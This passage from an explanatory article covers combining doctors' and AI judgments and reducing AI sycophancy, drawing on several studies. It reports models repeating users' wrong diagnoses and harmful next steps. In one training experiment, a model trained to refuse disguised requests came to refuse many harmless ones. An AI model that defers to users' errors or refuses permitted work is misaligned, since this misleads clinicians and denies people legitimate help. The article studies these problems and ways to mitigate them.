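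|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's answer | They can't | A doctor and an AI read the same scan separately |
| The person sees the AI's answer | From the AI to the person | Software displays its diagnosis beside the case |
| The AI sees the person's answer | From the person to the AI | A doctor asks for a second opinion and mentions a suspected seizure |
| Each sees the other's answer | In both directions | A doctor and a chatbot discuss the case |

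Keeping both answers hidden stops errors from spreading, but it doesn't remove the errors that the doctor and the AI would have shared anyway.

If only the AI sees the other's answer, it can repeat the doctor's error, and the doctor can mistake the repetition for confirmation. In a discussion, the doctor's guess influences the AI's reply, which influences the doctor's next message. After a few turns, the doctor and anyone reading the transcript may be unable to tell what the AI would have concluded alone.

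Withholding the doctor's answer from the AI is a stronger safeguard than telling the AI to ignore it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was instructed to ignore the clinicians' diagnoses but still often repeated them.

People are also drawn toward answers they have seen. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who saw an AI's estimate moved their own about halfway toward it on average, and apparently further under time pressure. Averaging the two estimates is sensible if the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate and make independent errors, but the pathologist's revised estimate is no longer a separate check on the AI.

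Doctors influence one another too. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for tests. At some centres the second reader can see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices in records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they couldn't see that decision and 33.0% of the time if they could. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, hiding the decision made almost no difference.

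The centres may have differed in other ways, since first readers also recalled slightly fewer women where the second reader was blinded. Cancer detection was about the same under both practices. However, Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of a programme where disagreements got no further review. Screening there caught 83% of cancers with blinded readers and 76% with unblinded ones.

A blinded second reader can find cancers that the first one missed. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers of 99,013 mammograms found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. Acting on every disagreement also meant further tests for the 530 women who did not have cancer.

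### A blinded procedure

A fully independent procedure for the doctor with the collapsed patient would have six steps:

1. The doctor studies the case and records an answer and a confidence, such as "seizure, 70%".
2. The hospital's software opens a new conversation with the AI, with memory and user profiles switched off.
3. The software sends the facts of the case and a neutral question, such as "What are the most likely causes of this collapse?" It leaves out the doctor's answer.
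4. The AI gives its answer, its confidence and the findings that support it.
5. The software saves both answers so that nobody can change them.
6. The doctor then sees the two answers side by side.

The doctor can still discuss the case with the AI afterwards. The saved answers remain a record of what each concluded separately, and the hospital can use them to measure how often each is right when they disagree.

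Saving the AI's first answer also keeps users from picking a reply that matches their own view. A doctor who suspects a seizure might otherwise run the same question several times and keep the reply with that diagnosis. The saved answer would then repeat the doctor's opinion, even though the doctor never told the AI what to say.

Software should enforce these steps, because busy people skip them. Everett and colleagues told clinicians to start a new conversation for each case. Six of the 43 clinicians who were supposed to answer before consulting the AI departed from the instructions at least once, for instance by continuing an old conversation or pasting in the case without their own answers.

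### Facts and questions that reveal the user's opinion

An AI can infer the doctor's opinion from the question. "Could this be a seizure?" names the suspected diagnosis, and "Which drug should I give after this seizure?" treats it as settled. Using the same neutral question for every patient avoids both problems.

Selective reporting of facts is harder to prevent, and it can mislead even an AI that reasons perfectly. Suppose that a patient's history makes a seizure three times as likely as a heart problem, but the electrocardiogram result is 12 times as likely with a heart problem as with a seizure. An AI with both facts puts the odds at 4 to 1 for a heart problem. If the doctor thinks the electrocardiogram is irrelevant and leaves it out, the AI puts the odds at 3 to 1 for a seizure. The AI has then adopted the doctor's error without seeing the doctor's opinion or making a mistake in its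 own reasoning.

Researchers usually keep the user's view out of the AI's input by supplying a standard case description that someone else has written. In a clinic, the doctor often writes the description, so it may reveal more of the doctor's view than the descriptions in the experiments did, even when the workflow is designed to hide that view from the AI.

Doctors would reveal less of their own opinion to the AI if they sent the original electrocardiogram and laboratory results instead of a summary. For bedside observations, the doctor could fill in a fixed form before naming a diagnosis. A hospital could also test whether the text sent to the AI reveals the doctor's diagnosis by asking colleagues to guess it. If they guess it more often from that text than from the full record, the text reveals the doctor's opinion.

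### Using the AI's confidence to choose

Once both answers are on record, the pair needs a way to choose between them. Jain and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study mentioned at the start, used the AI's confidence to choose. Their AI was a version of Gemini trained to check single sentences. For each sentence, it identified the factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It repeated this process 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

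The researchers checked these answers against labels from trained fact-checkers. Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the online raters' majority vote and 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy.

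The improvement was only 1.6 points because people replaced the AI on just 15% of sentences, where they were about 11 points more accurate than the AI. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which probably overstates the improvement slightly. Other cut-offs below 74% also gave better results than the AI alone.

This method, called *confidence-based routing*, fails if the AI is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem, and their rules kept the AI's answer on roughly 93% to 99% of questions.

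### Showing people the evidence but not the verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether AI assistance could improve the raters' work on the 280 uncertain sentences. They assigned separate groups, averaging 72 people, to work alone or with different parts of the AI's output. In one group, raters saw a debate, with one AI output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The table compares individual raters with those who had no assistance:

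| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations and reasoning | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
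| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| The same, plus confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other published figures. Raters who saw the AI's full argument and verdict became much more accurate when the verdict was right and much less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Search results with selected quotations were the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Offering raters double pay for high accuracy didn't stop them from following the AI's wrong verdicts.

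The combined system's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when several raters saw quotations and voted on each uncertain sentence. The quotations may not account for the whole rise, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so many of these raters may have had more practice. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Routing the uncertain sentences to them without any AI assistance gave a combined accuracy of 90.3%. In that round, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

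The strongest result is therefore that combining the separate work of people and an AI can outperform either alone. The benefit of showing people evidence may depend on how experienced they are. It also depends on the AI choosing the evidence without knowing what they think, because evidence chosen to fit a user's guess can mislead even when the AI gives no verdict, as in the number-rule experiment.

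Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 122 questions where its confidence was low. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller improvement could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the AI's first suggestion even when the second was correct.

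They also had the AI split questions into smaller parts, so that people could answer the parts it was unsure about. This helped with questions about long documents but not with detecting deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI wrote questions about gardening and never asked whether the assistant in the conversation was being deceptive. People can't correct the AI's mistake if it chooses which questions they see and leaves out the most important one.

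### Asking a third judge

Another option is to let a second doctor settle disagreements. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied this rule for yes/no questions. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Let pH be the accuracy of each person and pA that of the AI. If all errors are independent,

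accuracy = pH·pA + pH²·(1 − pA) + pH·(1 − pH)·pA

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with the AI. With doctors who are 75% accurate and an AI that is 80% accurate, the total is 60% + 11.25% + 15% = 86.25%. A majority vote of three doctors would reach 84.4%. The workflow with the AI would use an average of 1.35 doctors per patient, while the vote would use about 2.4, even if the hospital called a third doctor only when the first two disagreed.

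The second doctor must not know the first doctor's answer either. If the second doctor adopts that answer in half of the disagreements, accuracy falls to 80.6%, barely above the AI alone. Accuracy falls by the same amount if the second doctor is independent but the AI copies half of the first doctor's answers. Either way, the first doctor in effect casts two of the three votes in half of the cases.

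Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, political forecasts and criminal rearrests. It was more accurate than a three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was more accurate than the rule in every dataset. In five of the six, people's decisions overlapped more with one another's than with the AI's, so a second person often repeated the first person's mistake.

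Third judges can also reject correct warnings from the AI. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI in a study of 45,602 women's records. Pairs of specialists then reviewed the disputed cases, and at one of the two centres they reviewed every proposed recall.

Before this review, the first reader or the AI had flagged about a third of the women whose cancers were found only between screenings or at the next screening. Two human readers had flagged about 14% of them. After the review, roughly 8% were still flagged with the AI and 6% without it. The specialists had good reason to be strict, since their review also cut the share of women without cancer flagged for recall from 11.8% to 3.2%.

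The specialists overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later received a diagnosis. Other experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of these women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had pointed to the wrong place. The AI was right to flag these 36 women for recall, but the specialists could hardly have known that from the places it marked.

Replacing a reader with an AI saves work overall but creates more disputes. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time fell by 40% while reviews rose by 53%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports 32.1% less reader time and 60.3% more review readings.

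A second opinion is less useful if the user treats it as just more advice. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people got advice from an AI while judging whether film reviews were positive. Always adding a second opinion made them less likely to follow the AI's mistakes but also less likely to accept its right answers. Accuracy didn't improve significantly, whether the opinion was presented as coming from a person or from another AI. When people could choose whether to see a second opinion, those who asked for one sometimes avoided the AI's mistakes without rejecting more good advice, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI.

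### Listing disagreements and letting the user decide

Everett and colleagues built a system that leaves the final decision to the doctor. It labels each diagnosis by its source and gives arguments for and against it. Clinicians who had already answered could then revise their answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

The AI's label "both" was unreliable because the AI had already seen the clinician's answers. The AI also left the list out in 10% of cases. In a blinded procedure, the software would compile the list from the saved answers, and "both" would mean that the clinician and the AI had each reached the diagnosis separately.

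Labelling who made a suggestion may also help people question it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed marks that either an AI or another radiologist had made on mammograms. They corrected more errors when they knew who had made the marks (19.1%) than when they didn't (13.6%). The odds of a correction were about twice as high for the AI's mistakes as for a colleague's. This extra scrutiny didn't fully make up for the AI being a weaker first reader. Final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI went first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms.

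Answering first gives people their own view to compare with the AI's, but doesn't ensure that they compare the two well. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two logic questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars. The participants then saw advice GPT-4o had written beforehand, so their answers could not influence it. The researchers tried adding a warning, highlighting uncertain words, or giving guidance without stating the answer. These changes made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally also less likely to follow good advice. Only the warning improved people's choices between their own answer and the AI's, and only on the logic questions.

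Better results are possible when people can compare several answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people guessed first and then saw answers from two AIs. They then answered 81.7% of questions correctly, compared with slightly more than a third alone. Choosing the better AI for every question would have given about 75%. The result clearly shows complementarity, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from guessing first.

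### Testing whether an AI is independent

A hospital can test its AI on past cases where it knows the right answer and the doctor's original opinion. It runs each case twice, in a new conversation each time, first with the facts alone and then with the doctor's opinion added. It then compares the two sets of answers, separately for cases the doctor got right and cases the doctor got wrong.

Suppose that the hospital has 200 yes/no cases and the doctor was right on 150 of them:

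| | Facts only | Facts and the doctor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| AI right when the doctor was right (150 cases) | 120 | 141 |
| AI right when the doctor was wrong (50 cases) | 40 | 24 |
| AI accuracy | 80% | 82.5% |
| Doctor and AI both wrong | 10 cases | 26 cases |
| Ceiling | 95% | 87% |
| Doctor and AI disagree | 70 cases | 33 cases |
| Joint accuracy if the pair resolves 70% of disagreements correctly | 84.5% | About 82% |

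Telling the AI the doctor's opinion makes the AI more accurate but the pair less accurate. The AI gains 21 right answers and loses 16. The doctor already had all 21 of the gained answers, but only the AI had the 16 that were lost. Once the AI has seen the doctor's opinion, the hospital would do slightly better by always accepting the AI's answer than by letting the doctor choose.

A model can give different answers to the same question, so the hospital should run each version several times, as Lopez and colleagues did. Comparing the runs that include only the facts with each other shows how often the answer changes by chance.

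The test also needs enough cases in which the doctor was wrong. In the example, the AI had 40 right answers in those cases and lost 16 of them, or 40%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 55%.

The hospital should repeat the test for every model it considers, and test recommendations as well as diagnoses. When Lopez and colleagues showed models a list of potentially harmful next steps from a misguided clinician, the average share of those steps in GPT-4o's answers rose by 34 percentage points, compared with no more than about half a point for the Gemini 3 Pro variants. If a model passes this test, the hospital has less reason to hide the clinician's view from it.

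### What independence costs

Answering before consulting the AI takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first spent an average of 688 seconds on each case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's analysis first, but this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six clinicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the average for answering first rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant.

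Blinding also keeps a doctor's expertise from the AI. An experienced doctor may suspect a rare disease that the AI would never look for unless the doctor mentioned it. Blinding therefore gives up part of the gain that Lopez and colleagues measured with expert input.

A hospital can recover much of this benefit by consulting the AI twice. After saving the blinded answer, the software gives the AI the doctor's opinion and asks what evidence supports or contradicts it. In the example with 200 cases, the ceiling stays at 95% because the 40 right answers that the doctor missed are still on record. But the doctor must not count the AI's second answer as further confirmation, because the AI has seen the doctor's opinion.

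Letting the AI answer first is faster and keeps the doctor's opinion from influencing its answer, but the doctor may anchor on that answer. Anchoring can raise the average score if the AI is more accurate than the doctor. In the trial, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored at least as well as those who answered before seeing it. But the hospital no longer learns what the doctor would have concluded alone, so it can't tell how many of the AI's mistakes the doctor might have caught. To save time, the hospital could ask doctors to record their own answer first only in dangerous cases and in a random sample of the rest. Those records would also supply the past opinions needed for the independence test.

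## Prompts, sampling and training that make the AI hold its own view

A hospital can't always hide the doctor's opinion from the AI. The patient's record may already contain it, or the doctor may want the AI to respond to a particular suspicion. Ideally, the AI would then use the doctor's opinion when it is right and otherwise keep its own answer.

In the example with 200 patients, the AI that saw the doctor's opinion got 21 more answers right where the doctor was right and 16 fewer where the doctor was wrong. An AI that kept the gains and avoided the losses would be right 90.5% of the time. If the doctor and AI still resolved 70% of their disagreements correctly, the pair would be right for about 88% of patients, compared with 84.5% when the AI sees only the facts. No AI can fully reach this target, because it can't always tell whether the doctor is right.

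An AI that always contradicted the doctor would not solve the problem. On yes/no questions, it would be wrong about every patient the doctor got right, and its answers would be useless as a check because the doctor could predict them all.

### Warning the AI about the user

Lopez and colleagues tested three warnings on GPT-5 without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using the same 61 published cases as before. The first warning described the user as an inexperienced clinician. The second added a statement of doubt, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", before the clinician's list. The third combined the two.

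Without a warning, the misleading list lowered the share of runs that included the right diagnosis by 10.4 percentage points for GPT-5, 3.2 for Claude and 2.9 for Gemini. All three warnings removed this loss for GPT-5 and Gemini. Claude recovered too, and with the statement of doubt it included the right diagnosis slightly more often than when working alone (73.0% against 70.5%). The warnings also preserved the large benefit of an expert's list.

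The warnings did less to improve the ranking of diagnoses. Given the misleading list, Claude put the right diagnosis first in 35.9% of runs without a warning and in 40–43% with one. GPT-5 and Gemini hardly improved.

The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by how much harm each could do. The table shows the share of these steps that the models repeated, averaged over the three models:

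| Potential harm | Repeated in any of 20 runs: no warning | With a warning | Repeated in most runs: no warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Severe | 31.1% | 23.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

The warnings worked well against the milder steps but did little against the potentially fatal ones, especially for GPT-5. The percentages imply 27 potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 11 of them at least once without a warning, and between 10 and 14 with a warning.

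The warnings may have done so little harm because a list of diagnoses has room for both the clinician's ideas and the model's own, whereas a question with a single answer forces the model to choose. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 short factual questions, with users who suggested either the right answer or a wrong one. Of the 21 ways of phrasing the suggestion, "I am not very sure" influenced the models least in both cases, so expressing doubt reduced both the harm from wrong suggestions and the benefit from right ones.

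The models' accuracy changed by no more than two points when users described themselves as experts, so describing the user as inexperienced may work less well outside the clinical cases. Software that adds the same statement of doubt to every message also hides how sure the doctor is, which a good adviser would want to know.

Some expressions of doubt increase agreement. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to confirm personal choices with no correct answer, such as a name for a cat. Ending the sentence with "maybe?" produced more agreement than ending it with "right?" in 103 of the models, by 27 percentage points on average. The gap was still about 21 points when the user asked only whether to go with a name, so it is less likely to have arisen because a model can reasonably accept that either name is "maybe" better. A hospital would have to test the exact wording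 of a warning.

### Telling the AI not to agree

The simplest instruction is "do not be sycophantic", but its effects are unreliable. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how strongly a user's hint affected the answers of six models. Their score compares how often a model gives an answer when the user hints at it and when the user hints against it:

S = log₁₀ [P(answer | hint for it) / P(answer | hint against it)]

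A score of 0 means the hint makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gives the answer ten times as often when the user hints at it. On debate questions, the plain instruction reduced the score for some models but raised it for Llama 4 Scout. It also made two Claude models more likely to disagree with the user.

A longer prompt worked better. It showed the model ten worked examples in which the answer followed five steps:

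1. Identify what the user is suggesting.
2. Work out the answer if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Reason from general knowledge.
4. Answer as though the user had suggested nothing.
5. Weigh these results and give a final answer.

When users sounded certain, the prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. Without the prompt, the model gave an answer 25 times as often when the hint favoured it. With the prompt, the hint made almost no difference. The prompt overcorrected Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to go against confident users.

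A model that ignored everything its users told it would also score 0. Bhalla and Gligorić therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicit evidence for or against a claim under the same prompt, and the model still responded to the evidence. That is encouraging, but they checked only one model, and the debates had no correct answers.

Shapira and colleagues found a more general drawback in system prompts that warn models against deferring to the user. The prompts mentioned no other source, but the models adopted fewer answers from experts, textbooks and lookup tools as well as fewer of the user's suggestions. For the frontier models, the two declines correlated at 0.87. On half of the questions, the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong, so some of the changes the prompts prevented would have corrected errors.

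### Rewriting the user's message

Software can also reword the user's message before the AI answers. For example, it could change "I believe this was a seizure" to "Was this a seizure?" or "The user believes this was a seizure."

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 debatable yes/no questions about health, relationships and hobbies, each phrased as a question, a statement, a belief and a conviction. Two AI judges scored the replies for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and avoiding disagreement. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, statements produced more, and the scores rose further as the user sounded more certain.

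Rewriting users' statements as questions reduced sycophancy more than telling the model to avoid it. On the study's statistical scale, where lower numbers mean less sycophancy, replies scored 1.13 with no intervention and 0.51 with the instruction. They scored 0.16 when the answering model did the rewriting and −0.55 when a separate model did. The separate model probably helped more because the answering model never saw the original statement.

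Changing "I" to "the user" had a much smaller effect, from 1.42 to 1.19, than the plain instruction, which reached 0.73 on the same messages. Researchers had reason to expect a larger effect because, according to Seo and colleagues, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) had found that opinions in the first person produced more sycophancy than the same opinions in the third person.

The effect of attributing an answer to someone else also depends on who is named. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, an incorrect answer attributed to "an expert in this area" lowered accuracy by 16 points. Attributing it to ChatGPT lowered accuracy less, but also reduced the benefit when the suggestion was right. The most harmful phrasing was "we think", which presents the opinion as shared by the user and the model and lowered accuracy by 29 points, to 28%.

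Rewriting an assertion as a question is easy and keeps the topic the doctor wants to discuss. But "Was this a seizure?" still includes the suspected diagnosis, even though it hides how certain the doctor is. Dubois and colleagues used questions without correct answers, so they could not show whether the rewritten versions made the models more accurate or only less agreeable.

### Longer reasoning and repeated answers

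More reasoning before the answer reduced the effect of the misleading lists on some models. Lopez and colleagues found that GPT-5's loss fell from 10.4 points without reasoning to between 1.7 and 4.4 with it, and Qwen3's fell from 11.7 to 3.9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no consistent pattern. As described earlier, more reasoning also made GPT-5 much less likely to accept a valid correction.

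Asking a model the same question many times can help filter out some harmful advice. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged over all 21 model variants, the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. The share fell from 41.0% to 9.7% for severe steps and from 58.4% to 21.8% for mild ones. The filter kept 73.1% of the helpful steps from the experts' lists and removed 20.5%.

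These figures overstate the benefit for a doctor who would otherwise ask only once. Before filtering, a step counted as repeated if it appeared in any of the 20 runs. A step with a 5% chance of appearing in each run has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs, but a doctor who asked once would see it only 5% of the time. The filter would remove that step, but it would keep a step that appears in 60% of runs, and the doctor would then always see it.

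Repeated sampling filters out steps that a model copies occasionally, but not those it copies consistently. The filter removed every potentially fatal step for 10 of the 21 variants. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps and Llama 3.3 70B repeated 33.3%, because both had copied those steps in most runs.

### Training the AI to give the same answer

Prompts and filters leave the model itself unchanged. *Consistency training* changes the model so that its answer no longer depends on the user's opinion. For the heart-block case, it would work like this:

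1. Researchers give the model the case notes without the doctor's opinion and save its answer, such as "heart block".
2. They make a second version of the prompt with a mistaken opinion added, such as "I think this was a seizure."
3. They train the model to produce the saved answer when it sees the second version.
4. They repeat this for many questions, then test the model on new ones.

The method needs no answer key, because the model supplies its own training answers. But it can't correct a mistake the model makes without seeing the user's opinion. If the model overlooks the heart block when it works alone, the training teaches it to overlook it consistently.

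Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this with a version that acts inside the model. That version trains the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, to be similar with and without the opinion. They also tried the first method with answers that a much older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had written. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested:

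| Model | Before training | Same answer | Similar activations | Older model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 81.4% |

Both kinds of consistency training improved the four smaller models by about 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable of the five, had less room to improve and gained 3.2 points with the first method and 0.7 with the second. Its accuracy on questions without a user's suggestion fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with the first method. When it was trained on the older model's answers, that accuracy fell to 66.4%, which is a strong reason to use fresh answers.

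*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses a related design in which a teacher receives the neutral question and a student receives the same question with a user's wrong suggestion.

These tests can't show whether a trained model still benefits from users who are right. In the experiments by Irpan and colleagues, the user's suggestion was wrong in every training example and every sycophancy test. Even if the training worked perfectly, the AI would only answer as it does without the user's opinion. In the example with 200 patients, the pair would be back at 84.5%, without the extra gain from a doctor who is right.

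The model may also learn to ignore evidence that accompanies an opinion. If a doctor writes, "I think this was a seizure, because he bit his tongue," the model could disregard the bitten tongue along with the opinion. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test for it thoroughly.

Their separate experiment on harmful requests shows how such training can go too far. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse dangerous requests even when a user disguised them. The model's compliance with one set of disguised requests fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But its answer rate on a set of harmless requests that only looked dangerous also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%.

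### Training on users whose opinions carry no information

An older method trains a model on invented users' opinions about claims with known answers. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) applied this method to Google's PaLM models, using claims whose truth was unrelated to the user's opinion. The models then followed users' incorrect opinions less often. The method worked best after the researchers removed claims that the model could not evaluate on its own, because a model can't learn to favor the truth over the user's opinion when it can't identify the truth.

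What a model learns from such data depends on how often the users are right. If they are right half of the time on yes/no questions, their opinions contain no information, and the model does best to ignore them. But by the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, the opinion of a doctor who is right 75% of the time should triple the odds in favor of their answer. A model that has learned from uninformative users would leave the odds unchanged.

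Training data in which users are always right can teach a model to defer to them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training on arithmetic problems in which the user always gives the correct answer and the model confirms it. Earlier work had found that a model trained this way also confirms wrong answers. Ideally, the training data would include users of varying reliability and clues to how reliable each one is.

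### Training against unjustified changes only

A more selective method would penalise a model for changing its answer too much while still rewarding it for responding to evidence. In the earlier example, the suspicion of a doctor who is right 75% of the time should lower the AI's probability of a heart problem from 80% to 57%. The ideal penalty would therefore apply both to an AI that drops to 20% and to one that stays at 80%. Setting such a target requires estimating how reliable each user is and how much of their evidence the AI already has.

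*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* tried a simpler version on four small open models, training them on pairs of better and worse replies. One set of pairs taught the model to keep a right answer when the user merely objected. Another taught it to correct a wrong answer when it was given good evidence. The researchers trained with each set separately and then with both.

Training models only to resist pressure often made them less likely to accept good evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to unsupported objections 32.9 points less often after this training, but it also accepted good evidence about 50 points less often. Training only on evidence could make models more likely to give in to pressure. On mathematics problems, it made the same model 15 points more likely to accept evidence from a reference note, but also 11.7 points more likely to give in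 to pressure.

Using both sets helped, but the two abilities did not both improve in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. However, training Llama 3.1 only to resist pressure improved both on questions about obscure people and works, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

Even before training, the models treated evidence differently depending on who presented it. Llama 3.1 corrected 60.7% of its mistakes after reading a reference note, but only 53.9% when the user presented the same text as their own claim. Yet it gave up 70.5% of its right answers when a user suggested a wrong one without offering evidence.

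In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train five models, with separate rewards for resisting pressure, following the evidence in the prompt, staying consistent, avoiding mere agreement and being factually correct. On a separate test, the models' tendency to adopt a user's suggested answer fell by up to 17 points, although the training examples had contained no such suggestions. A reward for avoiding agreement could still discourage a model from agreeing with users who are right, so the balance between the rewards matters.

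Using a larger model doesn't seem to solve this problem by itself. Seo and colleagues found that larger models were better at resisting wrong suggestions but no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user's suggestion was also wrong.

### Training the AI to reduce the pair's errors

An AI that gives every opinion the right weight may still not be the best partner. As calculated earlier, it would become more accurate itself but would repeat more of the doctor's mistakes, which lowers the highest accuracy the pair can reach. The alternative is to train the AI on the pair's errors instead of its own.

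Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar introduced this approach in *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020). Ordinary training minimises the average of

loss(AI's answer, right answer)

Training for complementarity minimises the average of

loss(combination of the AI's and the person's answers, right answer)

An AI mistake does little harm if the person would have supplied the right answer, but a lot if the person would have missed it too. Wilder and colleagues trained a classifier together with a rule for deciding when to ask a person. They tested this on classifying galaxies and detecting the spread of breast cancer in tissue images, and the combined systems outperformed both people and machines working alone.

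A small example shows how a less accurate AI can be the better partner. Suppose 60% of a doctor's cases are routine and 40% depend on a subtle electrocardiogram. A hospital can choose between two AIs:

| | Routine cases | Subtle cases | All cases | Doctor decides routine cases, AI decides subtle ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 95% | 50% | 77% | |
| AI trained for its own accuracy | 95% | 60% | 81% | 81% |
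| AI trained for the pair | 75% | 85% | 79% | 91% |

The AI trained for the pair is two points less accurate alone than the other AI, but the pair does ten points better with it, because the other AI's strengths are mostly on cases the doctor already gets right.

The same principle would discourage mirroring. In the example with 200 patients, an AI trained for its own accuracy would learn to use the doctor's opinion, even though this makes the pair less accurate. An AI trained to reduce the pair's errors would learn to avoid this, but it could still use the opinion where this corrected its own mistakes without repeating the doctor's.

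Most attempts to make language models complement people don't change the models themselves. They merge answers with a formula, send uncertain cases to people, or use prompts such as the contrarian one described earlier. *CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, comes closer to the original idea. It trains a language model with simulated users and rewards each reply for its estimated contribution to the whole conversation, including the quality of the final result. But it aims to improve collaboration in general rather than to make the AI right where a particular group of people tends to be wrong, and simulated users may not make the same mistakes as real ones.

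Training for complementarity also needs data that few organisations have. Each training case must have a known correct answer and an answer from a person who had not seen the AI's. The medical platform that supplied the pooled diagnoses had collected more than 40,000 such answers, but many of its physicians had diagnosed too few cases to show where each of them tends to make mistakes.

The benefit can disappear when the users change. Suppose a new doctor reads electrocardiograms well but has little general experience, and is right on 70% of routine cases and 85% of subtle ones. If the hospital keeps the same division of work, the pair's accuracy with the specially trained AI falls from 91% to 76%. That is worse than the AI alone, at 79%, or the ordinary AI, at 81%.

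Doctors may also get out of practice at reading subtle electrocardiograms if the AI handles them for years, and records of their past performance would then no longer describe how they perform now. A hospital would have to keep collecting independent answers from its doctors and retrain the AI when their mistakes change.
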